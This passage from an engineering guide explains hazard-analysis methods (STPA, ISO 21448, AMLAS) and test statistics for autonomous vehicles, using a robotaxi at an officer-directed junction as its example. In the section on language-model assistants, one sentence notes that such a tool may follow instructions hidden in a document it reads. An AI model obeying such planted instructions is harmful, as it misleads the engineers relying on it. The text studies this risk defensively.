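System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from who or what controls the machine. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Its examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors on the lander's legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals but had left them out of the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Amazon's drones came down in Oregon in much the same way.

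The analysis has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system decide which losses they want to prevent. For the taxi, L-1 is death or injury, and L-2 is help that arrives too late at an emergency. The analyst then lists the states of the whole system that could lead to these losses in the worst conditions:

- H-1: The taxi is in the path of another road user who cannot avoid it (L-1).
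- H-2: The taxi obstructs the emergency services (L-1, L-2).

Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the taxi must not obstruct the emergency services". The list of hazards excludes "an officer is in the junction", because the designers cannot control it, and "camera failure", because it is a possible cause of a hazard.

**Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. In outline, the one for the taxi contains the following:

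| Controller | What it controls | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Traffic, by gesture | The movements of vehicles |
| Driving software | Brakes, steering and motor | Camera and lidar data, speed |
| Remote assistant | The driving software, by advice | Video and status messages |
| Taxi company | The software and where taxis may go | Logs and incident reports |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw at once. Here, the officer and the traffic light give the taxi conflicting commands, so the design needs a rule for which one prevails. The officer also gets less information from the taxi than from a human driver, who can nod to acknowledge a signal. The officer learns whether the taxi has registered the signal only when it moves or stays put.

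**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies them to the software's command to drive on.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the command is unsafe | The software drives on at green while the officer is holding the taxi's lane | H-1 |
| Not giving it is unsafe | The software keeps the taxi still when the officer waves it forward and a fire engine is waiting behind | H-2 |
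| Too early, too late or out of order | The software drives on when waved forward, but before the cross traffic has stopped | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software starts across and then stops in the middle of the junction | H-1, H-2 |

Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe action could come about. A controller acts on a process model, its internal model of what it controls and the surroundings. Many accidents happen because this model is wrong. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives four conditions for control: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process. The taxi can brake and its camera can record the officer, but if its process model doesn't include people who can overrule a traffic light, it cannot respond correctly.

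For a taxi that drives on at green while the officer is holding its lane, the scenarios might include these:

- The information is wrong. Glare on the lens makes the officer's raised arm disappear from the image.
- The information is right, but the software misinterprets it. The detector labels the officer as a pedestrian because few training images showed police in rain jackets.
- The information does not arrive in time. A bus hides the officer, and the software discards the instruction.
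- The information never reaches the taxi. The fire service has closed the road, but nobody has told the taxi company.
- The picture is right and the decision is wrong. The software recognises the officer's signal but gives priority to the light.
- The decision is right, but the taxi does not carry it out. It brakes on a wet road and slides into the junction.

Misinterpretation is harder to analyse in a learned component. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, an aircraft's braking software can register that the aircraft has stopped when its wheels lock in a skid. An engineer can find this flaw by reading the rule that turns wheel speed into "stopped". A learned detector has no such rule, so the analyst has to work out which situations might produce the wrong label, such as rain jackets, torches or an officer seen from behind, and pass them on as candidate triggering conditions and tests.

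Each scenario should lead to a requirement. For example, the bus scenario leads to "the taxi must follow the officer's last instruction until it detects a new instruction or has a clear view of the junction with no officer there".

STPA finds the bus and the missing nod, which the ESHA worksheet did not, but it could easily miss the hose. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but the analyst still has to supply the context for each action. "The software drives on when the officer waves it forward" looks safe until somebody mentions a hose across the road. Both methods would miss a local custom, such as police in one city using a torch to mean "stop", unless somebody who knows the custom takes part.

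### Choosing a method

Slides from the systems engineering society INCOSE classify the methods by the problems they address. Failure mode and effects analysis covers unreliable behaviour that is not dangerous, such as a taxi that will not start. STPA covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a failure, such as the taxi obeying the green light instead of the officer. Fault trees, HAZOP and STPA all cover dangerous failures. These categories overlap more than the slides suggest, since a failure analysis will also identify broken brakes, but they explain why a company with extensive failure tables may still miss hazards like the one involving the officer.

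| Method | Starts from | Most useful when | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Flows and signals | The interfaces are known | Surroundings that nobody has described |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Parts and functions | A detailed design exists | Harm with nothing broken |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Failure rates are known and causes are independent | Causes with no known rate |
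| ESHA | The surroundings | The team can visit the site | Timing, and why the machine errs |
| STPA | Who controls what | People and software share control | Things in the surroundings that nobody mentions |

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA, that in every comparison it found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They teach and develop the method and cite only workshop presentations as evidence, so the claim gives a buyer reason to try STPA but not to drop the other methods. The car safety standard ISO 26262 still lists failure mode and effects analysis and HAZOP as suitable for finding hazards.

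ESHA and STPA work well together for a machine that moves among the public. The team first surveys the surroundings with ESHA, then uses the results as contexts for the unsafe control actions in STPA, which is how the hose would get into the STPA table. Failure mode and effects analysis can follow when there is hardware to analyse, and a fault tree when someone needs the probability of a combination of hardware failures. This approach is feasible for a small firm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends that AI developers start with a pilot by one or two people, and estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks.

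### How to recognise a shallow analysis

Reviewers can find some faults in a hazard analysis just by reading it. Leveson and Thomas advise them to look for hazards that name a component or use the word "unsafe" without saying what is unsafe. A list of more than about ten system-level hazards is probably too detailed. A scenario that ends with "the software did not receive the signal" is unfinished, because nobody can prevent this without knowing why it happened. Analysts should not delete an unsafe action from the analysis just because a safeguard exists, since the remote assistant who is supposed to catch the taxi's mistake may be busy with another car.

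A subtler mistake is to give a cause where the context should be. "The software drives on because it has not recognised the officer" limits the analysis to failures of recognition, whereas "The software drives on while the officer is holding its lane" also covers a taxi that recognises the officer but still follows the traffic light. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps and beginners do not get stuck.

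Warning signs in an ESHA worksheet include empty columns, a list that nobody has checked against the site, and safety measures that are mostly instructions to users. The reviewer should also ask who took part. A team that analyses the junction without a traffic officer, or at least a taxi driver, has the same problem as the Bristol researchers who analysed rescue work without a rescuer.

Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that the value of a hazard analysis lies in what the analysts learn about the system, and that nobody can judge this from the result alone. Because poor work can still produce a tidy document, a reviewer can ask the analysts what surprised them and what the designers changed as a result. If nothing surprised the analysts and the designers changed nothing, either the design was unusually good or the analysis was shallow.

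Another check is to withhold a real incident from the analysts. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons the analysts did not know about a real accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. A company could do the same with an unpublished near miss from its own fleet. An analysis that omits the near miss needs more work, though including it does not rule out other omissions.

Developers also have a legal reason to search thoroughly for hazards. Harper and Caleb-Solly explain that under UK law, a developer arguing that a harm was unforeseeable must meet the standard of a competent specialist. Having overlooked a hazard does not help the developer's case if a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified it.

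### Language models as assistants

Hazard analysis is slow, repetitive and full of text, so language models are a natural tool to try. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, argues that they could make the work manageable for developers who would otherwise skip it. Researchers have since tried language models on HAZOP, STPA and the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 requires.

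The results so far are promising but limited. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a small case study of LASAR, a tool that helps with hazard analysis for cars, and reports that safety engineers found it useful. However, engineers may find a tool useful because it saves typing, so their approval does not show that it finds hazards they would have missed. *SAFARI* (2026) similarly concludes that the earlier research as a whole shows that language models could reduce manual work and support expert review, but consists mainly of studies of particular cases or systems.

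*SAFARI* is a larger test that uses real hazard analyses from industry to evaluate several leading models. The models have to describe hazardous events, rate their severity, exposure and controllability, and set safety goals. This is better evidence than a single case study, but the test depends on what the existing analyses cover. If the original engineers never thought of a traffic officer, a model that also leaves the officer out may not score lower.

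People may also rely on a model too much. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), which deals with the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. A long, fluent list of hazards makes this more likely. The tool can also create hazards itself. It may follow instructions hidden in a document it reads, or list different hazards each time it is run, which is a reason to analyse it like any other component. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool for STPA.

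Alexander's argument applies especially here, because a model can produce a complete-looking worksheet in minutes and the engineers who receive it may learn very little about their taxi. He advises great caution in using such models for safety engineering but does not rule it out. This is an expert's opinion, not a trial result, but it suggests a sensible order of work in which the team does its own analysis first and only then asks the model for additions. If the model suggests a fire hose that six people missed, the team should add it to the worksheet and find out why they missed it, because they have probably missed other things for the same reason.

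## Analysing hazards that arise without a fault

A hazard analysis of the taxi at the officer's junction lists ways it could go wrong, including several in which nothing has broken. Somebody still has to decide how rare each of these must be and what to change. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), sets out a procedure for this.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers systems that rely on complex sensors and processing to perceive their surroundings, from driver assistance at Level 1 to full automation at Level 5. It also covers remote assistance that could create a hazard. It excludes faults, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. An earlier draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives an example of such abuse, in which a driver uses a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands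 on the wheel.

### Insufficiencies and what triggers them

The standard divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the requirements, such as a rule that gives a green light priority over an officer's signal to stop. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a detector that misses officers in rain jackets. Either kind can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition causes it to produce hazardous behaviour.

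Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, use the example of a truck with sheets of ice on top. The car behind can only partly observe the truck's load, so it keeps its usual distance, which is too short if the ice falls. The car may then swerve into the next lane because its engineers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre. An analyst who looks only for wrong actions would miss the car's earlier failure to increase its distance.

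### The procedure

Clauses 5 to 13 are the working part of the standard. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises each of them. The junction entries below are illustrative.

| Clause | What the team does | At the officer's junction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specifies and designs the function | "Stop at red, go on green, give way to people" |
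| 6 | Identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria | Driving into cross traffic could kill, so the team sets a limit |
| 7 | Looks for insufficiencies and their triggers | The rules omit officers, and the detector misses rain jackets |
| 8 | Modifies the function if the risk is too high | An officer's signal now overrides the light |
| 9 | Plans verification and validation | Chooses simulation, a test track and road tests |
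| 10 | Evaluates known hazardous scenarios | Actors in uniform direct the taxi on a test track |
| 11 | Evaluates unknown hazardous scenarios | Taxis with safety drivers cover the city for months |
| 12 | Reviews the evidence and recommends for or against release | Checks that the limit from clause 6 holds |
| 13 | Monitors the system in service | Collects every case where an officer and a light disagreed |

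After any modification, the team returns to clause 5, because a fix can introduce new hazards. For example, a taxi modified to obey raised arms might stop in the junction for a pedestrian who is hailing it.

One modification is to improve the system, for instance by making it remember the officer's last instruction. The team can also restrict the function by keeping taxis away from streets the police have closed, or hand the decision to a person. The team can also guard against foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger pressing "continue" because the light is green.

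Under clause 6 of the standard, the team may drop a hazardous behaviour only if each resulting hazard is controllable in general or harmless. At this stage, the team does not consider how often the situation occurs. Putze and colleagues regard this as a step backwards from ISO 26262, which grades severity, exposure and controllability, and object that the standard gives no reason for the change.

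One advantage of the coarse filter, though, is that it keeps hazards that a finer one discards. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analysed a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly registers a road as suitable, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering. This hazard fell below the lowest safety level under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but it stayed in the analysis under ISO 21448 because it could cause severe injury and drivers could not always prevent it.

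### How much risk is acceptable

An acceptance criterion states the level of risk that the team will treat as reasonable. The standard lists several principles for choosing one:

- **At least as good overall (GAMAB).** The new system is no more dangerous than a comparable existing one.
- **Positive risk balance.** The system prevents more harm than it causes.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** The team keeps reducing the risk until further measures would be out of proportion to the benefit.
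- **Minimal endogenous mortality.** The system adds very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

These criteria can lead to different decisions about the same taxi. Under a positive risk balance, a company could accept some injuries at junctions where police direct traffic if its taxis prevented more injuries elsewhere. But clause 7 also requires that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users, so a taxi that regularly endangers traffic police is unacceptable even if it reduces injuries overall.

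Putze and colleagues point out that a company can satisfy the risk clauses of ISO 21448 without calculating anything, because the standard also accepts qualitative criteria. German regulations on autonomous vehicles treat compliance with the standard as enough to show that a safety assessment is up to date, so anyone judging a claim of compliance should ask which criterion the company chose and where it came from.

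### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the officer stands in plain view and the taxi stops | Area 2: a bus hides the officer and the taxi drives on |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an officer on horseback, whom nobody considered but the taxi would obey | Area 3: a local torch signal that nobody at the company has heard of |

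The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough to meet the acceptance criterion. When a test driver reports the torch signal, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, where engineers can work on it. If they make the taxi obey the signal and confirm that it does, the scenario moves to area 1. Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, so engineers have to use testing to estimate the risk those scenarios pose.

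### Loose definitions and a second edition

Putze and colleagues found that the 2022 standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of a hazard, a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency all depend on the term. Defining it by its causes would be circular, because the definitions of those causes refer to it. They propose starting from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. A company can adopt these definitions in its own documents now.

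The standard also takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262, which covers only injury to people. A robot mower that runs over a hedgehog, or a delivery robot that scrapes a row of parked cars, causes no harm by this definition. Engineers who apply the procedure to machines other than cars should widen the definition first.

ISO is revising the standard, but companies have to work with the 2022 edition for now. The German standards body DIN gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the work in its project listing, *Road vehicles*. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, entered the working-draft stage, an early step in ISO's process, on 3 July 2026. Its published scope is the same as the 2022 edition's, so readers cannot tell from it whether the definitions will change.

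### What people intend and what gets specified

The standard defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, although its name suggests that it is about what people intend. Putze and colleagues observe that what society demands, what engineers intend and what they write down can differ. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the difference between intended and specified functionality a semantic gap and give three causes of it.

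Hazards that arise without a fault have three causes. First, the surroundings are too varied and unpredictable to describe in full. For example, nobody can list every gesture a police officer might use to direct traffic. Second, the system itself is complex and hard to predict. Third, engineers now give machines decisions that people used to make by intuition or ethical judgement, and no one knows how to specify those decisions. For example, after a crash, a passer-by may start directing traffic at the junction before the police arrive. Most drivers would obey a passer-by who looks sensible, but it is hard to write down what makes someone look sensible.

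Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe two road scenes in which a car's sensors find much the same free space ahead. In one, the right lane of a motorway is congested and the next lane is clear. In the other, a school bus is waiting on the left, there is a school on the right, and lessons have just ended. A car specified to use free space up to the speed limit would drive the same way in both scenes, but any competent driver would slow down near the school.

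Tests derived from the specification cannot expose this kind of gap. A taxi designed to go on green will pass every test of that rule. The acceptance criterion can have the same gap. For example, a limit on collisions alone does not cover a taxi that blocks a fire engine. ISO 21448 treats an incomplete specification as an insufficiency, but somebody still has to notice what is missing.

### Putting numbers on the junction

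All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the taxi comes to a junction where an officer overrules the lights once every 2,000 km, and responds wrongly 1% of the time. In 5% of those cases, other road users cannot avoid a conflict with it, and 20% of the conflicts cause serious harm. The rate of serious harm is then:

1/2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.00000005 per km

This is 5 cases per 100 million km, or one case every 25 days for a fleet that drives 800,000 km a day.

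| Step | Assumed value | Across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| An officer overrules the lights | Once per 2,000 km | 400 times a day |
| The taxi responds wrongly | 1% | 4 times a day |
| Others cannot avoid a conflict | 5% | Once every 5 days |
| The conflict causes serious harm | 20% | Once every 25 days |

The calculation combines two formulas from the standard's annexes, both of which Betschinske and colleagues set out. The first multiplies the frequency of the trigger by the chance of a wrong response to give the rate of hazardous behaviour. The second multiplies that rate by the chances that the circumstances allow harm, that nobody can prevent it and that it is severe. The 5% here covers both the circumstances and the failure to prevent harm.

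Engineers can also run the calculation backwards. If the company will accept only one case of serious harm per billion km, the permitted error rate is:

0.000000001 ÷ (1/2,000 × 0.05 × 0.20) = 0.0002, or 0.02%

The taxi must therefore make one-fiftieth as many mistakes. The fleet would then cause serious harm at such junctions about once every three and a half years.

Developers can also meet the target by changing the function, which can save a great deal of work on improving the learned component's recognition. Suppose the taxi slows to walking pace whenever it detects flashing lights near a junction, so that other road users fail to avoid it in only 1% of cases and 5% of conflicts cause serious harm. The permitted error rate then rises 20-fold, to 0.4%.

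Putze and colleagues criticise the annex's formula for covering only one route to harm. In their ice example, the car can hit the ice either because it followed too closely or because it swerved badly, so the two risks have to be added. The taxi could likewise cause harm by driving on when it should wait, or by stopping halfway across. If the limit of one case per billion km is split equally among ten such routes, the permitted error rate falls from 0.02% to 0.002%.

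They also object that the formula treats its probabilities as properties of the world alone, although they depend partly on the system. A car that takes motorways more often will follow more trucks. When Waymo suspended freeway trips in November, its cars presumably drove a larger share of their distance on city streets, where officers direct traffic. If a similar change doubled the taxi's encounters with officers, the harm per kilometre would double without any change to the software. The numbers therefore need checking after a change of route or service area, as well as after a software update.

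An average error rate can also hide a dangerous condition. The taxi might err at 0.5% of these junctions in ordinary conditions and at 5.5% on rainy nights. If one encounter in ten happens on a rainy night, the average is still 1%.

### From the target to the learned component

Engineers training a detector cannot tell from a limit on harm per kilometre what to build. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO 21448 for recommending that such a limit be broken down into component requirements while being vague about how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), partly fills this gap with a method for deriving safety requirements for an AI system. It also sets out a life cycle for the system's datasets. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so someone must complete that analysis before applying the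 method.

For the taxi, the chain of requirements might look like this (illustrative):

- **The whole taxi** causes serious harm at these junctions at most once per billion km.
- **Its response** is wrong at no more than 0.02% of them.
- **The learned component** misses or misreads the officer at no more than 0.01%, which leaves the other half for the planner and brakes. It must recognise the signal from 65 metres away. At 40 mph, or about 18 metres per second, the taxi covers 9 metres in half a second of processing and another 54 while braking gently at 3 metres per second squared.
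- **The data** include officers in every local uniform, in rain, at night, with torches, from behind and half hidden by a bus.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how to trace each dataset requirement back to a safety requirement. It also discusses two relevant properties from ISO/PAS 8800, completeness and independence. Completeness means that the data cover the conditions in which the component will operate. Independence means, among other things, that the test data are not near copies of the training data. If pictures of one officer at one junction are in both sets, the component may pass the test because it has learned to recognise that officer's jacket.

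The component may meet its requirement in daylight but not on rainy nights. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the component's developers to identify this shortfall and report it to the team responsible for the wider system, which can then restrict the taxi's hours or add another safeguard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the specification to software that estimates a battery's charge, also describes repeated feedback between the two teams. If a supplier provides only an average error rate, the vehicle team cannot tell in which conditions the component falls short.

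*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York. The method is not specific to cars, so makers of drones and mobile robots can also use it. Its activities run alongside development and produce the evidence for a safety case. The six stages are scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

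*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always states its safety requirements in terms of performance and robustness. For the taxi, the 0.01% error rate is a performance requirement, and keeping to it in rain and glare is a robustness requirement. AMLAS is written for components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, so it does not fit a component that keeps learning on the road.

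*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) combines AMLAS with the SOTIF process for a single component, the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of safety evidence for such a component. A small company should plan for that much work before it decides to use machine learning for a task that a simpler method could do.

### Does a target met in one condition hold in another?

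*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) tests whether a lidar detector that meets a target in one condition still meets it under a possible triggering condition. The detector finds cars with four separately trained networks, at least three of which must agree, and then rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The paper uses two measures of uncertainty: how much the networks disagree about the car's position and size, and how low their confidence is.

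The target limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung chose a threshold that met the limit in one condition and applied it unchanged in another. They compared near and far cars, clear weather and rain, and two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. They then used a statistical test to determine whether the target held, failed or remained undetermined. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

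The test was conclusive in 168 of 240 cases when every frame was counted as independent evidence. At the 1% limit, one threshold consistently failed when moved from nuScenes to KITTI, some failed after a change of distance, and none failed after a change of weather. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved to distant cars or into rain usually failed for at least one measure of uncertainty.

Relying on a single summary score is risky, as the rain result shows. One common score measures how well a detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, but the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%. Even before any detections were rejected, wrong ones were more common in rain and were spread differently over the frames, and the score does not measure their frequency or their spread.

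Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after being moved to another condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Each correct detection they rejected was a real car missing from the planner's input. Thresholds chosen in the condition where they were used typically kept no more than 33%, so the move was not the main reason for the loss. A company that sets only the 1% limit could meet it with a detector that reports almost nothing. Patel and Jung recommend also setting a target for missed cars.

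These results depend on treating frames as independent, but consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings, the test was conclusive in only 5 of 240 cases. All five used the loose 10% limit, and the target was met in each. The data, when counted by recording, therefore do not show that any threshold failed in rain or at a distance.

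The shortage of data is the firmer finding. If the true share of wrong detections were 1%, the chance of finding none in n independent recordings would be about 0.99 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at 299 recordings. Choosing a threshold for the 1% limit therefore takes at least 299 error-free recordings in each condition, and testing it takes another 368. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain, and KITTI's has 45.

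The failure rates may not apply to commercial cars. The nuScenes networks received only about half of their planned training, and their combined detections matched 40% of the labelled cars. The rainy recordings also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the change.

The same arithmetic applies to the officer's junction. To show an error rate below 0.02%, the taxi would have to respond correctly at about 15,000 independent junctions of this kind in a row. The illustrative fleet encounters that many in 38 days. If only one in ten is on a rainy night, showing the same limit on the error rate for rainy nights takes just over a year. Until then, the company should treat rainy nights as unverified and limit the service accordingly.

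### Triggers that nobody has thought of

The main objection to this kind of analysis is that an engineer must think of a trigger before analysing it. For example, an engineer can calculate the risk from officers only after realising that officers matter. Even the improved formula from Putze and colleagues assumes that all harm comes from triggers, behaviours and events already listed. In the master's thesis *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) states that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

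Clause 11 of the standard requires that the risk from unknown scenarios also meet the acceptance criterion. The team has to show this with methods that do not depend on a list of scenarios, such as exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests. For example, a test driver can report that the taxi drove at an officer even if nobody had considered officers beforehand. Clause 13 requires the company to monitor the fleet after release and check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right.

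Simulation can speed up the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that write scenario layouts, run them in a simulator and flag those in which a navigation system breaks a safety limit. Each flagged layout is a hazardous scenario new to the team. But the agents build their layouts from conditions that the simulator can represent, such as clutter, narrow passages and objects that block the view. They might find that a parked van in a certain place causes a collision, but not that a person in uniform can overrule a traffic light, unless somebody had built that into the simulation.

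The reply therefore only partly answers the objection. Road tests can reveal triggers nobody thought of, but only those common enough to occur during testing. Rarer triggers appear in service, where the first evidence may be an accident, as with the collision that led to Waymo's recall over manual traffic control.

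## Testing, and estimating what remains undiscovered

A long road test without an accident is evidence that accidents are rare. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the distance driven, and showing that fatal accidents are rare requires an enormous distance.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car causes deaths at an unknown rate of F per mile, and every mile carries the same risk. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, so the chance of driving n miles without one follows the same arithmetic as a run of error-free recordings:

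(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−F × n)

If F is high, a long clean record is unlikely. Testers usually rule out any rate that would have given them less than a 5% chance of the record they have. At the highest rate they cannot rule out, the chance is exactly 5%, which happens when F × n is about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore:

F is at most about 3 ÷ n

For example, a car that has driven 3 million miles without injuring anyone could still injure someone every million miles.

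*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to fully autonomous cars. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that autonomous cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

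| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if no such event occurs) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Cars that are 20% safer than human drivers really are safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

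The distances in the bottom row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Improvements in injury and crash rates take far fewer miles to detect because injuries and crashes are more common than deaths. But a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a car that avoids nearly all minor bumps might still drive into floodwater.

The 275 million miles are also enough only if nobody dies. After one death, the limit rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

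A fleet of 100 cars now looks small. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Another pointed out that Kalra and Paddock were instead asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it on the roads in large numbers. A company that collects its 275 million miles while carrying paying passengers may end up with good evidence, such as published crash rates, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

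A clean record also supports only a modest prediction. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a tester who starts with no opinion about how reliable a system is. After a failure-free period of length T, this tester should put the chance of a further failure-free period of length t at:

T ÷ (T + t)

If the test is the only evidence, a vehicle that has driven a million miles without a failure has an even chance of driving another million without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of driving another ten million. A tester with good reasons to trust the design can predict a longer run, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than the test. In one example, a tester who sees a thousand hours without a failure and wants even odds of a million more must have more or less believed before the test that the system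 would run that long.

The calculations also assume that test conditions resemble those in service. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no known way to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. A hundred million test miles in dry Phoenix would therefore provide little evidence of how reliably a car would drive in Boston snow.

### An earlier result from aviation

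NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had already reached a harsher conclusion about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement that the software have at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

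The death rate for human drivers is a less demanding target. At 25 mph, it is about one death in 3.7 million hours, roughly 2,700 times as frequent as the failures that Butler and Finelli considered. A large fleet can therefore drive the distances needed to test cars, even though they are very long.

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still involve an impractically long wait. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculated a wait of 42 years even for a program that receives one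 input a minute and is tested at a thousand times normal speed.

### Why each update weakens the record

All these figures apply to one version of the software. If engineers change it after 200 million clean miles, the record strictly applies only to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software reliability assume every repair works, although there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the software. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from the repair.

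The effects of an update are harder to trace in learned components than in hand-written code. An engineer who changes one hand-written rule can often show which other functions use it. Retraining a network can alter parameters that affect every object it detects, so an update meant to stop a car braking for shadows might also make it brake late for a pedestrian in dark clothes.

The taxi fleet in the junction example drives 800,000 km (about 500,000 miles) a day, so it would cover 275 million miles in a year and a half. If the company releases new software every month, however, each version covers only about 15 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on that version's death rate is 3 ÷ 15 million, or 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the human rate.

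Most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the miles driven by earlier versions is too strict. A company can replay recorded drives through the new version, find where its decisions differ from the old one's, and concentrate testing there. The old miles are then still some evidence of the new version's safety, but how much is a matter of judgement. An assessor should therefore ask which version drove the miles cited in a safety claim and what has changed since.

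### The heavy tail

Repairing faults as they appear also gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and engineers repair them. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find and repairing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

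Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, applies a similar argument to the unexpected events a car encounters on the road. The distribution of these events has a heavy tail when many kinds are each very rare but together make up a large share of the total. Two vehicles with the same record at the start of testing can therefore have very different prospects, depending on how heavy the tail is.

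Suppose an airport shuttle and a city taxi each meet one dangerous surprise per 1,000 miles. The shuttle's surprises come in 10 kinds and the taxi's in 100,000, with all kinds equally common for each vehicle. Each vehicle drives a million test miles, and engineers fix every kind of surprise it meets.

| | Airport shuttle | City taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 10,000 miles | Once per 100 million miles |
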